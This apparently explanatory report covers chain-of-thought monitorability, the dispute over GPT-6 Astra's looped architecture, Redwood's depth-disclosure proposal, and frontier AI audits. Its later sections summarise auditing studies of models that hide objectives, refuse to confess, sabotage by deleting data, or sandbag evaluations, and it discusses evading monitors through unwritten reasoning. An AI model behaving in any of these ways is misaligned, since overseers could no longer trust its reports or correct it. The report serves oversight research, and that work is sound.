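Marking down a job applicant for a postcode or a name takes hardly any reasoning, so it resembles following the simple hints that models often use without mentioning them. These experiments did not test hiring, and a model might well mention a postcode. But an auditor who wants to know whether the postcode affects scores should change it and compare the results. There may be no such simple test for an AI agent that spends hours on a complicated task, so its chain of thought is more useful as evidence.

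### What outsiders lose when they see only a summary

Many developers show users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can remove hesitation, changes of direction and corrections, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An explanation written for the user may differ even more from the original, because it is meant to be clear or persuasive.

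Models' final answers omit the influence of hints more often than their chains of thought do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

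OpenAI tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. Monitors improved more when they could read the chain of thought behind the reply than when they saw only the reply. An employer that asks its screening model to explain a rejection and passes the reply to the applicant could therefore unknowingly give her an incomplete account.

Developers have legitimate reasons for keeping raw reasoning private. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and independent verification organisations, without publishing the text. The European code of practice is one precedent for such access. Developers also shared raw chains of thought with METR,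 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot assessment of frontier risks, and outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident used raw reasoning as evidence.

Davies and Bearman also want developers to report whether the chain of thought is readable and faithful, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much reading the chain of thought improves monitoring compared with watching actions alone. They reviewed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. Each measure appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company covered them all, and differences in method made the companies hard to compare.

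An outsider who sees only a summary of the model's reasoning can still plant a hint and check whether the answer changes. But if the summary doesn't mention the hint, the outsider cannot tell whether the full reasoning did.

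## GPT-6 Astra, a model that does some of its reasoning outside text

An outsider who has a model's full chain of thought can still read only the reasoning that the model wrote down. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that a new design let Astra do more of its reasoning without writing it down, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Researchers call unwritten reasoning "latent reasoning" or, less formally, "neuralese". Every language model does some of it, so the dispute that followed was about how much Astra does and how anyone outside OpenAI could find out.

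### What OpenAI confirmed

The technique in the report is called recurrent depth or the looped transformer. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He gave one figure, that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could not work out much in a single step. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, points out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

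Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible, which comes close to confirming that the model loops. But Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who writes about model designs, considered the looping highly likely though still unconfirmed, since a model could also reach twice GPT-4's depth with twice as many ordinary layers. On 5 December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

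Outsiders therefore have one figure, which comes from the company and compares Astra with another model whose depth the company keeps secret.

### How a looped transformer works

In an ordinary transformer, each word (or fragment of a word) passes once through the stack of layers as a long list of numbers. Each layer has its own weights and adjusts the numbers, partly using what it stored for earlier words. A model with 60 layers takes 60 steps to produce each new word.

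A looped transformer sends the output of some layers back into the same layers before moving on. Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs a block of 20 of them four times. The other 40 layers run once each, so the model takes 40 + (20 × 4) = 120 steps before the next word.

| Design | Layers to store | Steps before the next word |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ordinary layers | 60 | 60 |
| 120 ordinary layers | 120 | 120 |
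| 60 layers, with a block of 20 run four times | 60 | 120 |
| 60 layers, with a block of 20 run sixteen times | 60 | 360 |

Several small models already work this way. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, and Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 steps in total. One research model from 2025 was trained with a randomly varying number of loops, so whoever runs it can choose 8, 32 or 64.

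Looping mainly saves memory. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, but requires storing only half as many layer weights. Estimates of how much computation looping saves vary widely. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models used 50% to 90% less computing power to match ordinary ones. A September 2026 study that Raschka describes compared looped and ordinary models with about the same size, memory needs and computation per word, and estimated that looping cut the computation needed for training by 6.8% to 18%. The lower range seems a better guide to what a developer would give up by avoiding looping, although the largest models in that study had only about 54 billion weights.

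### Measuring how much a model can do without writing

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computing steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before and none of the results passes through readable text. Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, has since developed a more exact version.

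Opaque serial depth resets each time a model writes a word, so an ordinary model that writes 10,000 words of reasoning has about the same depth as one that writes a single word. Some experimental models instead feed their internal numbers directly from the end of one step into the start of the next. Their layers add up across steps, so a 60-layer model that did this 1,000 times in a row would have a chain of 60,000 layers.

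Counting layers is a simplification, since engineers have no exact definition of a layer and may not agree on what counts as one in a new design. Redwood counts elementary operations, each of which combines two numbers into one. For a standard transformer this comes to roughly:

depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ *h*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *s*⌉ + 17)

Here *h* is the length of the list of numbers for each word, *s* is the length of the text the model is reading, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs, so adding 8,192 numbers takes only 13 rounds.

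If *h* is 8,192 and *s* is 131,072, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations. An ordinary 60-layer model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160, and the looped model with 120 steps has a depth of 10,320. Redwood found no open-source reasoning model deeper than 17,000 and would be surprised if any secret one were more than twice as deep as that.

A low depth figure doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning, because a chain of thought that has become gibberish during ordinary training still counts as text. Redwood also concedes that its formula exaggerates the depth of one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by counting long sequences of trivial arithmetic. But a developer can calculate depth from a design before training begins, when it is still easy to change it. Monitorability is harder to measure precisely, since the result depends on which tasks the testers choose and how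 hard they push the model.

### Why Astra is harder to monitor

Most of the evidence that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also said it would not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit, which it did not specify, without new ways to show that its models behave well.

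The blog post *astra is hard to monitor* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra and found it by far the best GPT model at solving mathematics problems without a chain of thought, well above the trend of earlier models. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It had little time and could not complete its tests of how well Astra's monitors work when the model acts as an agent. Other outsiders will find it hard to improve on these tests, because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with written reasoning switched off.

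OpenAI says Astra became harder to monitor because it is more capable, not because of its architecture. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), chains of thought were useful because OpenAI rewarded its models for results and tried not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the models had no direct incentive to hide anything there. Now models mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything.

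Raschka supports part of this explanation. A larger ordinary model also does more computation that doesn't appear in its text, and it tends to write less because it has fewer mistakes to correct. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80% more than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. Raschka adds that OpenAI has hidden most raw reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, so ordinary users lose little. Outside assessors who can read the reasoning could lose more.

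Others are not convinced that looping played so small a part. The blog post argues that the decline was too large for greater capability alone to explain, and Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. The blog post adds that it would be worse if OpenAI were right, because a developer can remove looping from its next model but will not want to make that model less capable.

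In November, Pachocki and his team reported that some architectural changes help models reason without writing, and that getting better at predicting ordinary text in the first stage of training does too. draganover has gathered further evidence that better prediction helps. Both could therefore contribute to Astra's ability to reason without writing. The obvious way to separate their effects would be to train two versions of Astra that differ only in looping, which only OpenAI can do.

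### Does limiting the loops limit hidden reasoning?

Pachocki's figure is reassuring if a shallow model has to write out any long piece of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argued that ordinary transformers have to, because only text can carry results back to a lower layer. A model that loops a few times for each word can take more steps, but it seems to face the same restriction when it moves on to the next word.

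Some critics reply that whether a cap on loops per word limits hidden reasoning depends on how the model stores its intermediate results. An ordinary transformer keeps these results for every word it has read, and each layer looks up only what the same layer stored earlier. Some looped designs save memory by letting a later loop overwrite what an earlier loop stored. The first loop for a new word can then read a result from, say, the sixth loop for the previous word, and the new word's own sixth loop can build on that result and store a new one for the next word. This chain grows with every word, even if the words themselves are filler, so a cap of ten loops per word would not limit the total hidden reasoning in a long answer.

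OpenAI has said nothing that suggests Astra stores its results this way. If Pachocki's factor of two covers a whole answer, it rules the possibility out, but he did not say whether it covers a whole answer or a single word. Redwood's definition would remove the ambiguity because it counts the longest chain through everything the model does on a task, including any internal memory it stores and reads later. OpenAI could probably clarify this in one sentence, but outsiders would still have to trust that the statement was true.

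### Precedent and competition

Most of the alarm was about what might come after Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, wrote that the reported design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He accepted that Astra's looping seemed limited, but feared that OpenAI would scale it up until a model reasoned almost entirely without text. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, similarly argued that OpenAI could now massively increase the number of loops and destroy the value of the chain of thought.

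Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, was more worried about OpenAI's competitors. He told Pachocki that even if OpenAI stopped there, "others might" go further, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, thought that if the report was true, the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines.

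It is unclear how strong the pressure to add loops will be. Nanbeige's developers settled on two passes because more brought only small gains while making training slower and less stable. In the 2025 research model, performance on a test of everyday reasoning levelled off after about eight loops, but it kept improving in mathematics and programming, which are among the skills AI companies compete on hardest. If many loops turn out to work well in frontier-scale models, a company that avoids them could fall behind, and it would have no way of knowing whether its rivals were avoiding them too.

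OpenAI staff disagreed publicly about the value of protecting legible chains of thought. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 warning, was then working at OpenAI. He wrote that the day a leading company trained a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest in the current AI era, but that "this day is not today". His colleague Joshua Achiam thought chains of thought had always been too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard and that nobody should make their legibility a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a safeguard's eventual failure is no reason to break it before a replacement is ready. Shavit's argument is the stronger one for the next few years. Investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident relied heavily on chains of thought and could not have learned as much by any other method.

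### What Redwood wants companies to disclose

On 10 September, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out how AI companies could let outsiders follow these choices.

Companies would regularly publish the approximate opaque serial depth of their near-frontier models, and an outside assessor would verify the figures. A near-frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Each company would report the greatest depth among its models in real use and the depth of the models its staff use most. Redwood suggests stating each figure as a multiple of the depth of an open-weight model, calculated by the same published method. Readers could then work out what "twice as deep" meant, which nobody outside OpenAI can do when the comparison is to GPT-4.

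The figures would include prototypes that a company never plans to release. Redwood argues that a company can abandon a design more easily while it is experimental, and that public research on monitoring should not have to wait for a product launch. Ideally, companies would also disclose whether their agents pass internal numbers to one another instead of text, because depth does not fully capture that.

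A depth figure measures how much unseen reasoning a model could do, but not how well anyone can monitor it. So Redwood also asks companies to publish their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months and whenever a new design makes a near-frontier model significantly deeper. Outside experts would see the full results, check that the company had described them accurately, and run their own experiments. They would then publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets.

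Each company would also publish a policy on architecture. It would explain which designs the company thinks could weaken monitoring, what test results would persuade the company that such a design does not weaken it, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would like the policy to include roughly how much of its research computing and staff the company devotes to such designs, so that debate can start before they are finished.

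### Why look at the design as well as the behaviour

Outsiders can test whether people can monitor a model, but tests only cover the situations that testers thought of, while a limit on depth applies in every situation. Models often write out calculations that they could do without writing. They may stop doing this, and depth gives some idea of how much reasoning could then disappear from view.

Alex Mallen, another researcher who reacted to the report, added that looping had made it harder for outsiders to know that OpenAI was being safe. Excellent tests of monitorability might reassure them, but Mallen thought that none existed yet and that they would be very tricky to build.

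Astra also shows the limits of this approach. If OpenAI is right about the causes, a depth report would have shown only a modest change, even though the model had become much harder to monitor. Redwood recognises this and offers the measure as a complement to tests.

### Checking a design without seeing it

The proposal's most surprising suggestion is that an assessor could verify a company's depth figures without seeing its designs, by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false figures. Chiodo's experience that auditors need access to people more than to documents gives this some support. A company that wanted to publish a false figure would need everyone who had worked on the design and knew the figure was false to stay silent.

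Interviews with employees should be better at exposing lies than mistakes. An engineer might overlook a path through the model's stored results, as in the dispute over loops, and an assessor who had never seen the design would not know to ask about it. Interviews also work only if employees trust that the company will not punish them for speaking.

Letting one outside expert read the design under a duty of secrecy would be a stronger check than interviews, and courts already use such arrangements for trade secrets. According to Redwood, someone with the details of an architecture can get a reasonably good figure from an ordinary consumer AI model, so the calculation is not the obstacle. Interviews may still be worthwhile where a company refuses to let anyone see its design, since the alternative at present is a post on social media.

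### Trade secrets and the public interest

Redwood admits that its reports would reveal some intellectual property, but argues that the public has a strong interest in seeing how companies trade monitorability for performance. Achiam, however, argued that publicising a frontier model's technical methods helps competitors catch up faster, so each disclosure should require an extraordinary public interest. He was objecting to news reports about Astra, before Redwood made its proposal, but his argument applies to both.

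This objection has more force against some parts of the proposal than others. Disclosing how much of its research budget OpenAI spends on looped models would show rivals where it expects progress. A rounded depth figure would reveal much less, because researchers have published work on looped transformers since 2018 and the figure would not show which layers a company loops or how it trains them. Pachocki released a rough figure within hours when he thought it would calm people down, so OpenAI can hardly argue that such figures are too sensitive to publish.

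Looping saves computation, but that does not justify keeping it secret. Redwood's proposal would let a company use any design as long as it disclosed how deep its models had become. The real risk to the company is that customers, regulators and its own staff might object once they knew.

### How OpenAI has responded

OpenAI's public statements partly support Redwood's position. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls for mandatory safety standards for continued AI development, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Dean Ball, who has joined OpenAI, wrote during the dispute that independent experts should scrutinise the company's architectural decisions and give the government and the public their candid views. Ball wanted legislation to establish this, and compared the online argument over Astra to people shouting about a listed company's finances when they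 could be reading its audited accounts.

The November study also provides some of the evidence on architecture and monitorability that Redwood asked for. draganover wants every other leading developer to publish similar results. But these statements and results do not commit OpenAI to an externally verified depth figure. Kahn reported in September that Pachocki had promised more detail about Astra's architecture.

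OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the card for the original Astra. At that pace, a report every six months could describe a model that OpenAI had already replaced. Redwood's suggestion of an extra review whenever a new design makes a model much deeper may therefore matter more than the regular schedule.

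## The proposal for frontier AI audits, and what auditors find with more access

Dean Ball, who wanted AI companies to have something like the audited accounts of a listed company, had already helped write a detailed plan for such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) came out in January, eight months before the dispute over Astra. It proposed that independent experts use confidential information to examine the companies that build frontier AI. Some of its 48 authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain business if companies adopted the idea.

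Miles Brundage, the lead author, previously worked at OpenAI and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched publicly in the same month. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but mainly wants to develop standards and tools, and to give companies reasons to accept audits. He thinks the case for audits doesn't depend on expecting a catastrophe. Electricity and the internet led to industries that check safety, and AI gets less outside scrutiny than technologies that could kill far fewer people in a single accident.

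### What an audit would cover

Under the proposal, auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would also judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would do this with "deep, secure access to non-public information", so someone who tested only the public product would not be carrying out a frontier AI audit, however good the tests. The plan covers developers whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best, and it mainly concerns models whose weights are private. It has eight principles:

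1. Audits should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and harm that grows out of people's relationships with AI.
2. Auditors should examine the whole company, not just one model.
3. Every report should state how much confidence it offers, using one of four assurance levels.
4. Auditors should get deep access to confidential information, under controls that prevent leaks.
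5. A conclusion should lapse when the facts behind it change, and auditors should monitor for such changes.
6. Auditors should be independent experts who disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when they move to or from a developer.
7. Auditors should choose their own tests and record them well enough for another auditor to repeat. The company may correct factual errors but not dictate conclusions.
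8. Reports should explain their scope, reasoning and reservations. The company's board would get the full version, and the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

Misuse includes cyberattacks and fraud. Unintended behaviour includes an AI agent permanently deleting important files. Information security covers the theft of weights or customer data, and the last category includes emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues checked these categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that they covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did significant harm.

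That is a reasonable test, but a database of incidents will mostly miss slow changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, which the proposal excludes by design. Its examples also don't include discrimination against job applicants or welfare claimants. A rejected applicant would still need someone to audit the hiring software, and under the proposal, frontier audits should accompany checks on particular uses.

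### Why they would audit the whole company

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it. The auditor might examine the public chatbot while staff use a riskier model internally. The company might loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so the system in use is no longer the one the auditor tested. A model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation might still do harm as part of a long automated task. Or the product might be secure while the computers that store its weights are not, and a thief who copied the weights could run them without the product's safeguards. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

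Auditors would look at a company's software, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for a large amount of computing power may have used it to train a model the auditors don't know about.

### Four levels of assurance

Each AI Assurance Level (AAL) requires more access than the one below it and relies less on trust. Grey-box access, which begins at AAL-2, gives an assessor some but not all of a model's internal information.

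| Level | What the auditor sees | Duration and rough cost | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through a black-box interface, with its chain of thought; some internal documents; a few key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
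| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; all training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | Years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent audit teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

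An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor takes the company's word for most other things, and some industries would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks whether the company followed its release rules, which can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. An AAL-3 conclusion should be very likely true, but someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity still would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. An AAL-4 conclusion should convince even that person. The idea comes from arms control, and one proposed use is checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

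The levels measure the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. An AAL-3 audit could establish with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. A customer who sees "AAL-3" in an advertisement could easily mistake it for a safety rating.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

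Speed may be a bigger problem than cost for companies of this size. An AAL-2 audit that took several months could, like Redwood's six-monthly reports, describe a model the company had already replaced. Findings about how the company decides what to release would stay accurate for longer, which is another reason to audit more than the model.

### The argument for confidential access

The main argument for the proposal goes roughly like this:

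1. Buyers, insurers and the public cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one.
2. Publishing more information cannot fix this by itself, because some of the key facts are rightly confidential and many take expertise to interpret.
3. People have good reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself.
4. So independent experts need access to the confidential facts, and should publish conclusions that others can rely on.

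Careful developers are at a disadvantage when buyers can't tell them from careless ones. Suppose customers would pay $10 a month more for a model from a careful developer, but believe that only half of developers are careful. They will pay at most $5 extra for any model. If being careful costs $7 per customer, a careful developer loses $2 on each one, while a careless developer keeps the whole $5. Careful developers will be tempted to become less careful, and customers will eventually stop paying extra. A trustworthy audit that cost less than $3 per customer would let a careful developer charge the full $10 and cover the cost of both the care and the audit.

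Buyers can, however, test some things themselves. An employer can run paired applications through hiring software, and anyone can test a public model for the errors that matter to them. But they cannot check how well the company guards its weights, or whether it has a more dangerous model that only its staff use. According to Brundage and colleagues, even professional evaluators mostly had no more access than an ordinary user at the end of 2025, and some companies did not name the evaluators they had used. The claim that buyers can't tell is therefore much stronger for hidden practices and rare disasters than for everyday quality.

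Some secrecy is clearly justified. A company that published exactly how it protects its weights would help thieves, and a published test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons could contain dangerous information. But companies also withhold information that would do little harm if published, such as a rough figure for opaque serial depth. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies could and should publish more. Their argument holds as long as some decisive facts must stay confidential, and the details of how companies secure their weights are enough to meet that condition.

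Other industries show that both self-assessment and outside audits can fail. Before the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, regulators had left too much of the certification to the company. Enron and Wirecard had outside auditors and still collapsed in fraud. The paper therefore proposes a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. It also matters who pays the auditor.

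Even if all three premises are true, there may be alternatives to confidential access. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Kroll and colleagues suggested for public agencies, could let a company prove facts about a model without showing the model to anyone. Brundage and colleagues find this promising but say the methods are not yet efficient enough for practical use at scale. Proofs can also settle only precisely stated questions, which rules out questions such as whether managers ignore safety staff.

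The argument also depends on auditors finding more of what matters when they have more access. Researchers have tested this by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, from the United Nations University, describes this auditing game. Developers often train a model using a reward model, which scores its answers. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, so that it learned to exploit those flaws for higher scores. They also trained it not to admit this.

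The teams knew nothing about the objective at the start, and three of the four found it. The fourth team failed to find it. That team could only send inputs to the model and read the outputs, without seeing the training data or the model's internal activity.

Several of the successful methods depended on access. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, pointed auditors to the documents about flaws in reward models. Auditors sometimes found the same documents by searching the training data by meaning, without looking inside the model. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation also helped, because it was more likely to reveal the objective there than when it wrote as an assistant.

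The result is only suggestive. Just one team had restricted access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data also contained documents that practically described the objective, which made access to the data unusually valuable. A real model might develop a bad objective that no one had written down.

People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Later in 2025 the company therefore built AI agents that could play it repeatedly. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with tools for chatting, searching data and examining internal activity found the objective in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were again essential.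 But the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

### A larger test, with less reassuring results

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single model with 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers, most of them connected with Anthropic, taught each behaviour in two ways: with example conversations that displayed it, or with documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave four models for each behaviour.

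An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's 10 final guesses was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time when it also had the best additional tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied pieces of text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. This required more access than an ordinary chat window gives, but no access to the model's internals.

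White-box tools did worse. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One tool changed models' internal activity to push them towards honesty, but the models then often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

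More access can make an investigator worse only if it fails to ignore unhelpful information, as this agent did. The agent also missed good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, sparse autoencoders pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. A more capable investigator might do better, since the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than the best models available at the end of 2026.

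One of the planted behaviours resembles what Transluce later found in real models. The target gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the target, and no white-box tool helped. When a helper model prompted the target to write users' messages, the target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts.

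The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing. The agent succeeded with them only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor examining a real model cannot know whether it resembles the easy models or the hard ones.

### A saboteur that does not hide

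Auditors do much better when a model does not try to conceal its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or damaging code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

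The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of an intention to sabotage, was lost among thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring ones. An outside auditor who saw only the summary would probably have missed both.

The experiment supports the modest claim that Anthropic's audit would catch a current model that openly sabotaged the company. Treutlein and colleagues did not include models that hide their intentions or recognise when they are being tested.

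### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, with less success. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models and another tried to work out which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their true abilities in tests. An auditor who missed this could approve a dangerous model as harmless. Two of the models were sandbagging. The other three had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, which the first team had added to mislead the auditors.

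The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly classifying all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Examining internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagger, but it also gave false alarms that made the results hard to trust. The auditors then got up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

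Being able to train the model was the most useful form of access. After the auditors trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test it was failing, it performed at its full ability. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon may only need to train it briefly, test it again and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, though they warn that real sandbaggers might resist it better than models that researchers have trained to underperform.

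### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued for wider access before any of these experiments. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so black-box tests can reveal failures but can't show that there are none. These tests also can't separate a model from the filters around it, so an auditor may not know whether the model is safe or a filter is hiding its faults.

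White-box access lets auditors search more systematically for inputs that make a model fail, because they can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output. This method works best on images, because text cannot change by tiny amounts. Auditors can also train the model a little to see whether dangerous abilities return.

Internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that a model lacks a fault. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box testing could only collect conversations in which it did not. Finding that nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence, because a model cannot adapt to information it does not represent.

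Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, training data and the results of internal tests, which they call outside-the-box access. An auditor who could see that a model learned from the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people, for example, would know which biases to look for. Internal reports can also show how the company responded when it found a fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts more weight on black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for any audit because queries show what a system does rather than how documents describe it. It goes too far when it says that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is true of a simple scoring formula, but Transluce's experiment suggests that a frontier model may answer differently depending on who seems to be asking.

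The auditing games support Casper and colleagues' case for giving auditors training data and permission to train the model more clearly than their case for letting auditors read its internal activity. Where the games compared methods directly, clever black-box tests often did better than white-box tools. A developer could fairly cite this result to resist handing over everything at once, but it would be a weaker argument against showing auditors the training data.

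### Should developers decide how much outsiders see?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier AI, is more cautious. It holds that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work, because internal teams know their systems best. Outsiders can repeat a company's tests, use their own methods or supply expertise the company lacks. But few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely, and some tests are impossible to repeat without revealing trade secrets.

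Brundage and colleagues agree with much of this, including that auditing does not replace internal safety work. The disagreement is over who decides when an audit happens and what it covers. The Forum describes developers engaging assessors when and as deeply as the developers think useful. A developer with that control can steer outsiders away from its weakest point without lying. Under the January proposal, auditors could change the scope of an audit when they found something unexpected, and could draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refused access without good reason.

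The shortage of auditors is a better reason to delay compulsory audits than to leave developers in charge of assessing their own systems. If every frontier company suddenly needed an AAL-2 audit, many would probably get a poor one. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and training academic researchers to join audit teams, but both would take time.

### Letting auditors in without letting the weights out

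A leak of a model's weights could harm the public as well as the company. Several measures could reduce the danger. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors could run almost any analysis on a model without being able to copy it. This is hard to build because some results would let a skilled auditor work out the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one.

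A company can also bring auditors into a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and employs more than 300 of them from about 80 countries. The company can also divide its secrets among several auditors so that none of them sees everything, or give them monitored laptops. Confidentiality agreements would add legal penalties. Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to roughly that posed by an ordinary employee. Employees may even pose the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers, who bring their knowledge with them.

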